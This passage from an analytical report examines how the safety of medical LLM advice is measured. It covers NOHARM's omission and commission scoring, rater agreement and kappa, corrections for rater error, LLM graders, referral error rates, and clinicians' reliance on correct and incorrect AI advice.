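| 3, 2, 1 | The action should not be recommended | Recommending it (commission) | 3 mild, 2 moderate, 1 severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops one tier. If all three gave a pregnancy test for the invented woman a 9, a model that didn't mention it would make a severe error of omission. If they gave "antibiotic, and review in a week" a 1, a 1 and a 2, a model that recommended it would make a moderate error of commission.

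The experts' ratings are fixed, so evaluating a new model only requires finding which of the listed actions its answer contains. An LLM does this matching and a second LLM checks it. The researchers then calculate precision, the share of the model's matched recommendations that the experts rated appropriate, and recall, the share of appropriate actions that the model included, with severe errors weighted most heavily. They combine the two as F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.64, below the average of 0.70, because F1 is closer to the lower of the two values.

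The first version of the study tested 31 LLMs, and 76.6% of their errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues revised the study in 2026, adding newer models, four clinical tools that search medical literature or guidelines before answering, and 1,000 variants of the cases with clinically irrelevant details changed. The main analysis covers 20 LLMs and the four tools. Depending on the system, the advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Every model did worse on the variants than on the original cases, even though the right care was the same.

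The upper figure, about one case in four, comes from the worst system in the group, so it is a poor summary of the field. The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing, which made a severe error in 37% of cases, more than any model. That comparison is relevant to a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, but less relevant to one whose own doctor would have acted sensibly.

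Omissions outnumber wrong actions partly because of the method. Each appropriate action on a long list counts as an omission if the answer leaves it out, whereas a wrong action counts only if the answer includes it. The automatic grader also often scores an action as missing when the answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a consulting doctor might leave to the colleague who asked. Wu and colleagues acknowledge all this, and suggest that the real error would be for a clinician to treat the answer as a complete plan.

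But brevity can't be the whole explanation. In the first version, models that recommended more actions did not make fewer harmful errors overall. Prompting GPT-5 to be less restrained improved its safety score, but the same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse, presumably because it was already recommending enough and the extra actions were bad ones.

The benchmark *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission and harm from commission on separate scales for six models. The average omission score ran from 0.79 to 2.28, and no model's average for commission exceeded 0.61. The models rank differently on the two scales. GPT-5.2 scored much lower than DeepSeek V3.2 for harm from commission (0.09 against 0.48) but higher for harm from omission (1.13 against 0.85). A hospital that tested only for dangerous recommendations would prefer GPT-5.2 and might not notice its omissions.

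In the first version, ten generalist physicians answered a subset of the cases. They scored below the best LLM on safety and below the average LLM on completeness, but the researchers found no difference in restraint (avoiding inappropriate actions). The physicians' errors, like the LLMs', were therefore mostly omissions.

The revision replaced the small group of ten with a randomised study of 101 US physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. They did two cases with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher when physicians had access to AI, but still lower than those of leading LLMs working alone. One reason, according to the chat records, is that physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Physicians who used it exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it. If they had added all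 its recommendations to their own plans, including the inappropriate ones, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or GPT-5.4's recommendations in those chats.

These results come from written plans, so physicians lose marks for anything they know but don't write down, as with guideline scores. The study shows that physicians' plans become more complete when judged against the specialists' list, but it can't show how many patients would have been injured.

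Safety scores in the first version were only moderately correlated with models' scores on general AI benchmarks and on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. A model's reasoning ability, size and release date made only a minor difference. A buyer therefore can't assume that the model with the best exam results gives the safest advice. In the revised study, the four clinical tools did better as a group than the four leading generalist models and did not differ significantly from one another.

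Companies have been quick to cite such results. Phull (2026), Doximity's chief medical officer, announced in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that the company's tool had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on NOHARM, but gave no scores.

*MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a company's benchmark of diagnostic safety, includes models released later in 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first of 20 models with a score of 73.5, but it was not statistically distinguishable from the next four, which scored between 68.5 and 71.1: two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, scored −116.6, worse than a policy of escalating every patient. The scale differs from NOHARM's, so the scores don't show whether newer models make fewer severe errors by the specialists' ratings. AI models, including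 some of those ranked, wrote the reference answers. The developers also set aside the harder cases. In an audit, answers counted as unsafe against the reference answers in 27.0% of the cases set aside, compared with 14.8% of those kept, so the benchmark understates how often models fail with complex patients.

### Kappa

All these rates depend on raters' ability to recognise harm. The usual way to check this is to give two raters the same material and compare their answers, but the percentage of agreement is misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two raters each flag 78 of 1,000 responses as harmful, but only 26 responses are flagged by both. They disagree about 104 responses and agree about the other 896, so their agreement is 89.6%, even though they agreed on only one in five of the 130 responses that at least one of them flagged.

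Kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each flagged 7.8% of responses at random would both flag 0.6% and both pass 85.0%, so they would agree 85.6% of the time. Kappa is then (0.896 − 0.856) ÷ (1 − 0.856), or about 0.28. By a common convention, values between 0.21 and 0.40 count as "fair" agreement.

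The physicians who rated care in the 2025 rollout of AI Consult version 2 agreed about as well as this imaginary pair. Korom and colleagues asked 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to judge the clinicians' care, not the model's advice, from the records of 5,666 visits. They scored history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Two physicians independently scored each of 1,387 visits.

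| What the physicians scored | Scores within one point | Kappa for whether there was an error |
|---|---|---|
| History | 77.8% | 0.260 |
| Investigations | 66.0% | 0.285 |
| Diagnosis | 69.1% | 0.232 |
| Treatment | 67.1% | 0.223 |

The middle column is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because two people picking scores from 1 to 5 at random would land within one point of each other 52% of the time. A 2 and a 3 are also within one point, though only one of them means an error. Roughly half of the visits contained a treatment error by these physicians' scores, so a kappa of 0.223 means that in about 61% of visits two physicians agreed on whether there was an error, compared with 50% by chance.

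The physicians' ratings differed despite a training call, regular sessions for questions and an agreed example for every score on every scale. They were working from short notes, though, and came from countries where doctors treat the same complaint differently. If the notes don't mention a chest examination, one rater may assume the clinician didn't do one, while another assumes the clinician did it but didn't record it.

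Raters agree much more on narrower questions. When physicians in the NOHARM study decided whether an answer contained a listed action, their average kappa was 0.784. Raters also agreed fairly well on the appropriateness of the actions themselves. The three ratings fell within a three-point band for 95.5% of the options judged appropriate or inappropriate, compared with about a fifth expected from random ratings. This figure excludes the uncertain options, where disagreement is probably greater. Even so, asking whether a patient should have a pregnancy test seems to produce more consistent answers than asking whether a whole consultation was safe.

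### Calibrating the Kenyan raters

For the record review of version 1, Agweyu and colleagues tried to settle disagreements between raters before they could affect the results. They chose 30 Kenyan medical officers from 162 applicants, gave them a half-day workshop, and had each of them score 30 practice records. Four of the study's authors had already scored the same records and met to agree on reference answers.

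A rater's answer could differ from the reference by one step if both were of the same general kind. If the reference was "mostly", a rater could answer "somewhat" but not "entirely" or "not at all". Answers to yes-or-no questions had to match the reference. For harm, a rater could confuse low with moderate, or severe with life-threatening, but not moderate with severe. A rater passed if no more than half of their answers were off by one step and none were off by two.

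All 30 raters passed. The workshop may have succeeded, but the test does little to distinguish careful raters from erratic ones, because nobody failed it and half the answers could be one step off. It also measures agreement with four people, two of whom worked for the company that runs the clinics.

The results suggest that evaluators still differed in strictness. One evaluator supplied 10 of the 37 major safety concerns. No evaluator reviewed more than four batches of 30 records, so this person saw at most 120 of the 1,469 records and flagged at least 8% of those as major. The other evaluators together flagged about 2%. This evaluator may have received unusually bad records, or may have been right while the rest were lenient. But replacing this one physician out of 30 could have lowered the rate of major concerns from 2.5% to about 2%.

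A second evaluator independently scored a random 10% of the records. This is a reasonable check on common judgements, such as whether a note was adequate, but a limited one on harm. At a rate of 7.8%, about 147 records would include only 11 or 12 that the first rater had flagged as harmful, so agreement on those would be little evidence that the ratings of the other hundred flagged records are reliable.

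An earlier audit of the same version shows how much the choice of raters and scale can matter. Penda's quality team scored 100 random cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). They gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not assess the last case because the notes had too little detail. They found no unsafe responses. If the true rate of harmful advice had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of raters were evidently applying different standards. Penda's team was assessing its employer's tool, and it used a single scale for quality and harm, so a mostly helpful response with one risky suggestion could score a 3 or 4.

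### Correcting a rate for rater error

When harm is rare, even good raters can make it look more common than it is. A rater's *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of truly harmful responses that the rater flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of harmless ones that the rater passes. If p is the true rate of harm, then

observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Suppose, for illustration, that the Kenyan review had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, neither of which Agweyu and colleagues measured. The observed rate of 7.8% then gives 0.078 = 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p), where p is the true proportion of harmful responses. The first term on the right is harmful responses correctly flagged, and the second is harmless ones flagged by mistake. Solving gives p = 0.028 ÷ 0.75, or about 3.7%.

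About 55 of the 1,469 responses would be truly harmful. Raters would catch 44 of them and miss 11. They would also flag 71 of the 1,414 harmless responses. More than half of the 115 flagged responses would therefore be false alarms, even though each rater correctly judges 95% of harmless responses.

The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions, and above all to specificity.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True rate implied by an observed 7.8% |
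|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.99 | 8.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 7.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 3.7% |
| 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 5.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 11.5% |

The true rate could be well below 7.8% or well above it. If raters rarely raise false alarms but miss much of the harm, the published figure is too low. The correction also widens the study's 95% confidence interval, from 6.5–9.3% to about 2.0–5.7% under the first set of assumptions, and this still treats the sensitivity and specificity as exactly known.

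A sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 are at least plausible. Two raters with that accuracy, making their mistakes independently, would each flag 7.8% of responses and both flag about 2.6%, as in the hypothetical example above, where kappa was 0.28. Physicians in the rollout had similar kappas, but they were judging something different and far more common, so this is only a rough check. Other combinations of sensitivity and specificity would also give a similar kappa.

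The formula also assumes that every response is either truly harmful or not. That is reasonable for a wrong drug dose. But the researchers later described many of the major concerns in the Kenyan review as judgement calls, and these may have no correct rating.

### Models as graders

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use LLMs as raters. Korom and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and o3 the same instructions as the physicians and found slightly higher agreement between model and physician ratings than between the ratings of two physicians. On whether the history contained an error, kappa was 0.260 between two physicians, 0.283 between GPT-4.1 and physicians, and 0.306 between o3 and physicians.

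A model can agree with doctors more than they agree with one another if it rates more consistently than they do. Inconsistency in both physicians' scores lowers their agreement, and replacing one physician with a more consistent rater reduces that effect. Higher agreement is therefore some evidence that the models were less erratic, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the models share.

The model graders' scores also showed a larger benefit from AI Consult. By the physicians' scores, clinicians with the tool made 12.7% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reduction was 21.5% by GPT-4.1's scores and 19.1% by o3's. The gap between the models' and physicians' estimates was just as large for history taking, but for investigations GPT-4.1's estimate was slightly lower than the physicians'.

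There are two explanations, with opposite implications. One is that random errors in the physicians' scores hid part of a real effect. Such errors shrink the difference between two groups to Se + Sp − 1 times its true size. With the values assumed above, a true fall in errors from 20% to 16%, a reduction of a fifth, would appear as a fall from 20% to 17%. If the models were more accurate than the physicians, their larger figures would be closer to the truth.

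The other explanation, which Korom and colleagues raise themselves, is that clinicians with AI Consult had spent weeks adjusting their notes until an LLM stopped flagging problems, so another LLM would naturally rate those notes highly. The tool and both graders were also OpenAI models, and OpenAI funded the study and took part in its analysis. A grader's agreement with physicians can't rule this explanation out, because its ratings could match theirs well on average and still be too high for notes written in the style LLMs favor. The physicians' smaller figure seems safer to quote, because they did not know which visits had involved the tool and have no obvious reason to favor the same style.

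A model may also be biased when it grades its own answers or those of a closely related model. A Claude Opus model did the main scoring for *IatroBench* and was also one of the six models tested, where it had the lowest omission score. Wu and colleagues checked for favouritism by repeating their grading with models from different companies, and OpenAI's models still performed best when Claude and Gemini were the graders. Their grader also had an easier task, matching answers to a list, and its agreement with physicians (kappa 0.804) was about the same as that between physicians.

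A grader that works in one setting may not work in another. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's scores with those of medical experts for 45 answers in each of three languages. On a five-point scale, the scores were within a point for 95.6% of Thai answers, 88.9% of Chinese answers and 64.4% of Japanese answers. On safety, the model scored the Japanese answers 0.60 points lower than the experts did and the Thai answers 0.13 points lower.

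The difference between languages may come from the experts rather than the model. The model's average safety score ranged only from 4.20 to 4.27 across languages, while the experts' average ranged from 4.36 in Thai to 4.87 in Japanese. Different experts scored each language, and the Japanese group may have been more lenient, but 15 questions per language are too few to tell. Either way, a hospital in Nairobi would need to check a grader against its own clinicians before trusting it.

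*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a jury of LLMs to score answers on seven dimensions of harm, replacing the physician ratings that make benchmarks like NOHARM slow to build. A jury can average out errors specific to one model, but not errors that all its members share.

### Double rating and adjudication

Having two people rate every response, and a third decide when they differ, can reduce the effect of human error. Under the same assumed accuracy, and if all three raters make their mistakes independently, this would flag about 59 of the 1,469 Kenyan responses, compared with the 115 flagged by single raters. Of these 59, about 49 would be truly harmful and 10 would be false alarms. The observed rate would be 4.0%, close to the true 3.7%. The extra work would be a second rating of every response and a third rating of about one in ten.

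Real raters' errors are correlated. If a note omits the patient's age, everyone who reads it is likely to misjudge the dose, and physicians trained in the same system learn the same habits. So adjudication would help less than this calculation suggests, though it would still remove the effect of a single unusually strict rater.

The way raters settle disagreements also affects the final ratings. In the Turkish study, the two reviewers rated every answer separately, then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus. Discussion can bring out a fact that one reviewer missed, but it can also let the more confident reviewer prevail. A third rater who doesn't know the first two ratings avoids this influence but may miss the same fact.

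NOHARM counts an error as severe only if three physicians all call it severe. This rule nearly eliminates false alarms but downgrades some errors that really were severe, so NOHARM's severe rates are more likely to be too low than too high. The rule is sensible for comparing models, but a hospital looking for dangerous advice in its own records should investigate anything that either of two raters flags. With the assumed accuracy, that would catch 96% of harmful responses but also flag nearly 10% of harmless ones.

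When two physicians had scored the same visit, Korom and colleagues gave each score half weight, which took less work than deciding who was right. This is adequate for comparing two groups of clinicians if the raters are equally inconsistent about both, but it leaves the error rate within each group as uncertain as before.

When rating every record twice costs too much, researchers can choose more carefully which records get a second rating. In a random 10% sample, most second ratings go to records that nobody thinks are harmful. In the Kenyan review, a second opinion on every flagged response and a few hundred unflagged ones would have given estimates of both false alarms and misses, for less than a third of the cost of rating everything twice. Researchers can also publish the individual ratings, as Agweyu and colleagues have done, so that anyone can recalculate the harm rate without the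 strictest rater.

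## Measuring missed and unnecessary referrals

A referral sends a patient to a specialist, a hospital or a better-equipped clinic. Bad advice can miss a referral the patient needs or recommend one she doesn't. The invented woman with the missed period may die if she goes home with an antibiotic instead of a referral. If a clinic sends every woman with low abdominal pain to hospital, many of them lose a day's wages and the fare for no benefit, and they take up appointments that sicker patients need.

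Raters who score one record at a time can recognise a missed referral, but they tend to overlook an unnecessary one because some of the harm falls on patients in other records. In emergency departments, for example, giving low-risk patients too much priority adds to crowding, which *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* links to worse outcomes. A single harm score also does not show which of the two errors a tool makes, and correcting one tends to make the other more common, so it is better to count them separately.

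### Two error rates and one threshold

Under-referral rate = patients who needed a referral and did not get one ÷ all patients who needed one

Over-referral rate = patients referred without needing it ÷ all patients who did not need one

Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients need a specialist. A tool estimates each patient's probability of needing one and advises referral if the estimate is above a threshold that the clinic sets. For the figures below, we assume that clinicians follow the advice.

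| Threshold | Patients referred | Missed referrals | Under-referral rate | Unnecessary referrals | Over-referral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 365 | 5 | 5% | 270 | 30% |
| 10% | 220 | 15 | 15% | 135 | 15% |
| 30% | 96 | 40 | 40% | 36 | 4% |

Lowering the threshold from 30% to 10% finds 25 more patients who need a specialist but adds 99 unnecessary referrals, or about four for each patient found. Lowering it again to 5% finds 10 more and adds 135 unnecessary referrals, or about 14 each. At all three thresholds, the tool is equally good at distinguishing patients who need a specialist from those who don't. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the right threshold. It is highest (92.4%) at 30%, where the tool misses 40 of the 100 patients who need a specialist, and a tool that referred nobody would be 90% accurate.

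If a missed referral is w times as bad as an unnecessary one, referral is worthwhile when the patient's probability of needing it exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + w). With w = 9, the threshold is 10%. *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* judges GPs' decisions against the 3% risk at which Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends referral for suspected cancer. By this formula, a 3% threshold is right if a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

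LLMs usually write "refer" or "manage here" without giving a probability, so nobody sets their referral threshold explicitly, and it can change when the developer updates the model. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* gave physicians an LLM's advice on a patient with chest pain. Repeated prompts produced consistent advice during the study in 2023, but by May 2024 the LLM sometimes answered the same prompts by advising a stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. *Evaluation of ChatGPT's reliability in answering questions about short stature* found a larger shift, with GPT-4 recommending a specialist in more than 80% of its answers and GPT-4o in 34.3%. Some of the referrals that GPT-4o no longer recommended may have been unnecessary, but a clinic that had tested GPT-4 would have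 learned little about GPT-4o's threshold.

Published rates also use different denominators. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four studies of tools that advise patients how urgently to seek care. All four tools followed fixed rules, since no study of an LLM met the review's criteria. In a Dutch study, an app told 14 of 126 people not to call a doctor when a telephone nurse judged that they should. That is 11% of the 126, but 16% of those the nurse thought should call. A Finnish study reported that 97.6% of its tool's advice was safe and that 17.2% was under-triage, meaning less urgent than a nurse thought right. These figures are compatible only because the study counted some under-triage as safe.

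### Models err in both directions

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang et al., 2026) compared five LLMs with ten physicians on three yes-or-no questions: whether a patient can manage at home, needs an in-person visit, and needs a resource such as a test, scan or specialist referral. Three physicians answered for each case, and their majority answer to the original wording counted as correct. GPT-4o was correct in 91.7% of answers and the physicians in 90.5%, though the physicians' figure is probably inflated because their own answers determined which answers counted as correct. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did.

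The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite cases to change the patient's gender or tone but not the medical facts. More colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5's by 16. Some rewrites may have accidentally changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Qwen2.5 still lost an average of 15.6 points on the question about tests and referrals, while GPT-4o lost 2.6. Both models are old by late 2026. The question also combines referrals with blood tests, so the results don't give a separate over-referral rate.

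*Dental-TriageBench* (2026) found the opposite error. Nearly 80% of its cases need referral to at least two areas of dental care, but models tended to name too few. They missed necessary referrals without clearly avoiding unnecessary ones. The question format may explain part of the difference. A cautious model can answer yes to a yes-or-no question, but it can stop too early when it has to produce a list, as with the omissions in NOHARM.

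A referral can also go to the wrong place or happen too late. If the invented woman gets an appointment at a gynaecology clinic in three weeks, a simple count would include this as a correct referral, but the appointment would help her no more than a missed referral. *CPGPrompt* (2026), a method for turning guidelines into steps that an LLM can follow, identified every test case that needed referral across three guidelines. It did worse at choosing the right pathway, with F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.77.

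*From risk classification to clinical action* scores each part of a referral separately. Five public LLM interfaces each assessed 20 cases of diabetic foot disease. They agreed with the reference answer on whether to refer in 89 of 100 outputs, on urgency in 92, and on the specialty in 68 of the 75 outputs where it applied. For one patient, four of the five got some part of the referral wrong, so asking a second model would have been a weak safeguard.

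### The patients nobody checks

Experts decide beforehand which patients in a benchmark need a specialist. In a working clinic, that judgment usually comes from the specialist who sees the patient, so clinics seldom get it for patients who aren't referred. Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion verification bias.

At the 10% threshold in the table, the clinic misses 15 patients. Suppose that only three of them come back to the clinic or appear in its records after a hospital admission. The clinic then knows of 88 patients who needed a specialist, including the three it missed, so its under-referral rate appears to be 3.4% instead of 15%. If specialists write back about every patient they see, the clinic learns of all 135 unnecessary referrals. A manager would count 45 unnecessary referrals for each missed one, although the true ratio is nine to one, and might raise the threshold when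 it should be kept or lowered.

Even a large dataset can't reveal missed referrals if it contains only referred patients. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care* used 45,039 requests for specialist appointments to develop and test models that decide which to authorise. Reviewers then re-examined a random sample of 1,750 later requests, and the kappa between them was 0.54. This can show whether the models block patients who need an appointment, but it can't detect patients who needed one but whose doctors never requested it. *Clinical Decision-Making of Artificial Intelligence vs Medical Professionals in Patients With Syncope* has the same limitation. GPT-4o and 18 clinicians assessed GPs' referral letters about patients who had fainted, so the 18 months of follow-up cover only patients whom GPs chose to refer.

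Other researchers treat the clinicians' decision as the correct answer, which has the same drawback as in the tumour board studies. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same clinic as the physician for 67.1% of 39,375 emergency patients.

Researchers may also exclude the patients for whom a missed referral would matter most. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, discuss a study in which AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, interviewed 100 urgent care patients before their appointments. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, a sensible precaution that also prevented the study from showing how often AMIE would miss an emergency.

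### Finding the missed referrals

Researchers can contact patients again to check referral decisions. In Rwanda, Menon and colleagues planned for community health workers to follow up every patient on day 5, and on day 14 if symptoms had not fully resolved. The workers would ask about symptoms and any other care the patient had received, and photograph the form that a health centre returns after a referral. A panel of doctors would judge each referral decision twice, first from the transcript alone and then with the follow-up information. Researchers could then distinguish poor decisions from reasonable ones that turned out badly.

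Follow-up does not reveal every missed referral, however. A patient may recover despite needing a referral, and two weeks is too short for most cancers to become obvious. The Rwandan protocol also excludes emergencies and anyone unwilling or unable to be contacted later or to attend a health centre if referred. Missed referrals may well be more common among these patients.

Data on later hospital visits are easier to collect. A US study in Alamoudi and colleagues' review compared a COVID-19 triage tool's advice with patients' emergency department visits over the next 48 hours. The tool had flagged 14 of the 16 patients who went, but with so few patients its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 62% to 98%. The study found no visit in that period for 53% of the patients the tool had advised to seek emergency care. Some of them probably didn't need it, but others may have ignored the advice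 or been unable to go.

A more direct remedy is for specialists to assess a random sample of the patients who were not referred. At the 10% threshold, the clinic keeps 780 patients. If specialists assess 200 of them and find four who needed referral, the clinic can estimate that it missed about 16 referrals among the 780, an under-referral rate of 16%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 5% to 32%, so even 200 assessments give only a rough answer. Sampling more heavily from patients just below the threshold, and weighting the results to correct for it, would narrow the range. As with harm rates, a few false alarms would distort the estimate. If specialists wrongly flagged 2% of the patients who didn't need referral, the estimated number of missed referrals would roughly double.

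*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided sampling by having a physician examine every patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers saw 660 patients, drafted a care plan for each and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. A physician then examined and treated each patient independently. In the 491 visits with properly blinded ratings, the health workers said they would normally refer 77% of patients to a physician, while the physicians judged 24% to be seriously ill. At least 53% of patients in these visits would therefore have been referred without being seriously ill. Some of them may still have needed a physician, so this figure is not an over-referral rate. The two percentages also don't show how many seriously ill patients the health workers would not have referred.

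The Nigerian study also suggests that reading notes is a poor substitute for examining patients. Academic doctors read the plans written before and after the LLM's feedback for 59 patients, selected mostly because the physicians' harm ratings were high or had changed sharply. By the academic doctors' ratings, the feedback reduced the share of plans with any error by 15.8 percentage points. By the ratings of the physicians who had examined the same patients, the reduction was 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. The academic doctors had more training and may sometimes have been right where the two groups disagreed. Examination is also an imperfect standard. When researchers offered blood tests to adults with relevant symptoms, about 11% of the patients in that analysis had results consistent with anaemia, and the physicians had not ordered a test for most of those patients.

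### A chatbot between the patient and the specialist

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at two hospitals in western China. Many patients there go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral letter. The chatbot, PreA, runs on a small OpenAI model. It interviews the patient through a phone app for about three and a half minutes, then writes a report with the history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist reads the report just before the consultation.

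The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it, and included 2,069 in the analysis. The patients saw 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. For patients who did not use PreA, specialists received a report that gave only age and sex. The first three outcomes in the table were the trial's primary outcomes.

| Outcome | Type | PreA alone | No PreA |
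|---|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | Workflow | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Value of the report for coordinating care, 1 to 5 | Specialists' rating | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Ease of communication, 1 to 5 | Patients' rating | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Satisfaction, 1 to 5 | Patients' rating | 3.99 | 3.41 |

Results were about the same whether or not staff helped. Specialists in the trial also saw more patients per shift than matched colleagues outside it (28.5 versus 24.8), but that comparison is weaker because specialists were not randomly assigned to take part.

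The reduction in consultation time is the most reliable result because it comes from electronic records. Even after spending about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, specialists saved roughly a minute per patient. Patients, however, spent about 6.7 minutes with the chatbot and specialist combined, compared with 4.4 minutes without PreA. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, points out that almost any structured report would seem more useful than one giving only age and sex. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have raised their ratings.

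None of the trial's outcomes measured patients' health. As Basu notes, the trial did not check diagnoses against a reference standard or count repeat visits or adverse events. It also did not test decisions about whether to refer, since every patient had already come to see a specialist. The outcomes also did not include whether patients had come to the wrong department, a mistake patients can easily make when they choose their own specialist.

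In a later analysis, PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7% of cases. In most of the other cases the specialist had recorded no diagnosis to compare, and disagreement was rare. Because the specialists had read PreA's report before writing their notes, this agreement does not independently confirm that the diagnoses were right. Tao and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell notes written with PreA from notes written without it. It did little better than chance, which they take as evidence that specialists were not simply adopting PreA's conclusions. Basu considers this weaker evidence than a record of which suggestions each specialist accepted, changed or rejected.

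### When specialists are scarce

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that in triage a single catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. This is convincing when patients can get a scan the same afternoon, but when appointments are limited, false alarms can cause misses. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example can see only 150 of the clinic's patients in time and takes them in random order. At the 5% threshold, 365 patients are referred, and about 39 of the 100 who need a specialist are seen. At 10%, about 58 are seen, and at 30%, 60 are seen. The 30% threshold had by far the worst under-referral rate, yet here it gets slightly more of the patients who need a specialist seen than the 10% threshold does. If the hospital sorts referrals by urgency, the lower thresholds recover much of their advantage.

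Both errors do more harm when the hospital is far away. An unnecessary referral may use up a family's savings, while a patient wrongly kept at a remote clinic may be unable to return when the illness gets worse. Some patients can't make the journey at all. According to *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, a medically sound plan may be less useful if it gives families only generic help with reaching care. For the invented woman, "go to hospital today" is the right advice in Nairobi. At a clinic six hours from an operating theatre, the same advice is incomplete unless it also tells the clinical officer to arrange transport and warn the hospital.

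To judge whether a referral was missed or unnecessary, raters need to know what the clinic can do itself, how far away the hospital is and how long patients wait for an appointment. Menon and colleagues ask their panel to judge separately each management plan's potential for harm and whether it suits the resources available to community health workers in Rwanda. These two judgements are hard to separate for referrals, because advice to wait a week for a specialist may be safe only where an appointment is available in a week.

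## Experiments that give clinicians correct and incorrect advice

Raters can judge that it would be dangerous to treat the fictional patient with a missed period for an infection and see her again in a week, but their ratings don't show whether a clinical officer would follow that advice. To find out, researchers give clinicians written cases with advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong. No patient's care depends on the clinicians' answers, so following bad advice harms no one.

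In this design, the clinician reads a case and records an answer without help. The researchers then show the model's advice, and the clinician either keeps the first answer or changes it. Suppose the clinical officer first writes "urinary infection", then reads advice to test for pregnancy and orders the test. The advice has corrected a mistake. It would have caused one if the officer had planned the test but dropped it after reading advice to give an antibiotic. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell whether the officer followed the advice or had already planned to do the same thing.

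### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Two rates, from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues, summarise how well clinicians use advice that differs from their own answer:

Relative AI reliance = cases where the clinician changed a wrong answer to the correct advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was correct

Relative self-reliance = cases where the clinician kept a right answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

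A clinician who judged advice perfectly would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Any shortfall in the first measures under-reliance, and any shortfall in the second measures over-reliance in the strict sense, where a clinician gives up a correct answer.

A clinician who copied all advice would follow 100% of the correct advice and reject 0% of the wrong advice. One who ignored all advice would score 0% and 100% on these measures, and one who tossed a coin whenever the advice differed from their own judgment would score about 50% on each. In all three cases the two rates add up to 100%, because the clinician is no more likely to follow correct advice than wrong advice. A total above 100% is evidence that clinicians can tell correct advice from wrong advice.

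Neither rate includes cases where the clinician and the model are both right or both wrong, although in practice the model may often make the same mistake as the clinician.

### CORA

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, calculated both rates for 46 physicians from 21 countries who treat skin disease. Their tool, CORA, retrieves passages from guidelines and a textbook. An LLM, Llama-4 Scout, then chooses an answer and lists the passages it used. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each cited passage supported the answer, and gave a final answer. The wrong advice came from CORA's own mistakes, not from errors planted by the researchers.

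Across 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. In the 171 decisions where the physician was initially wrong and CORA's answer was correct, physicians switched to CORA's answer 110 times. In the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and CORA's answer was incorrect, physicians kept their own answer 31 times.

Relative AI reliance = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

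Relative self-reliance = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

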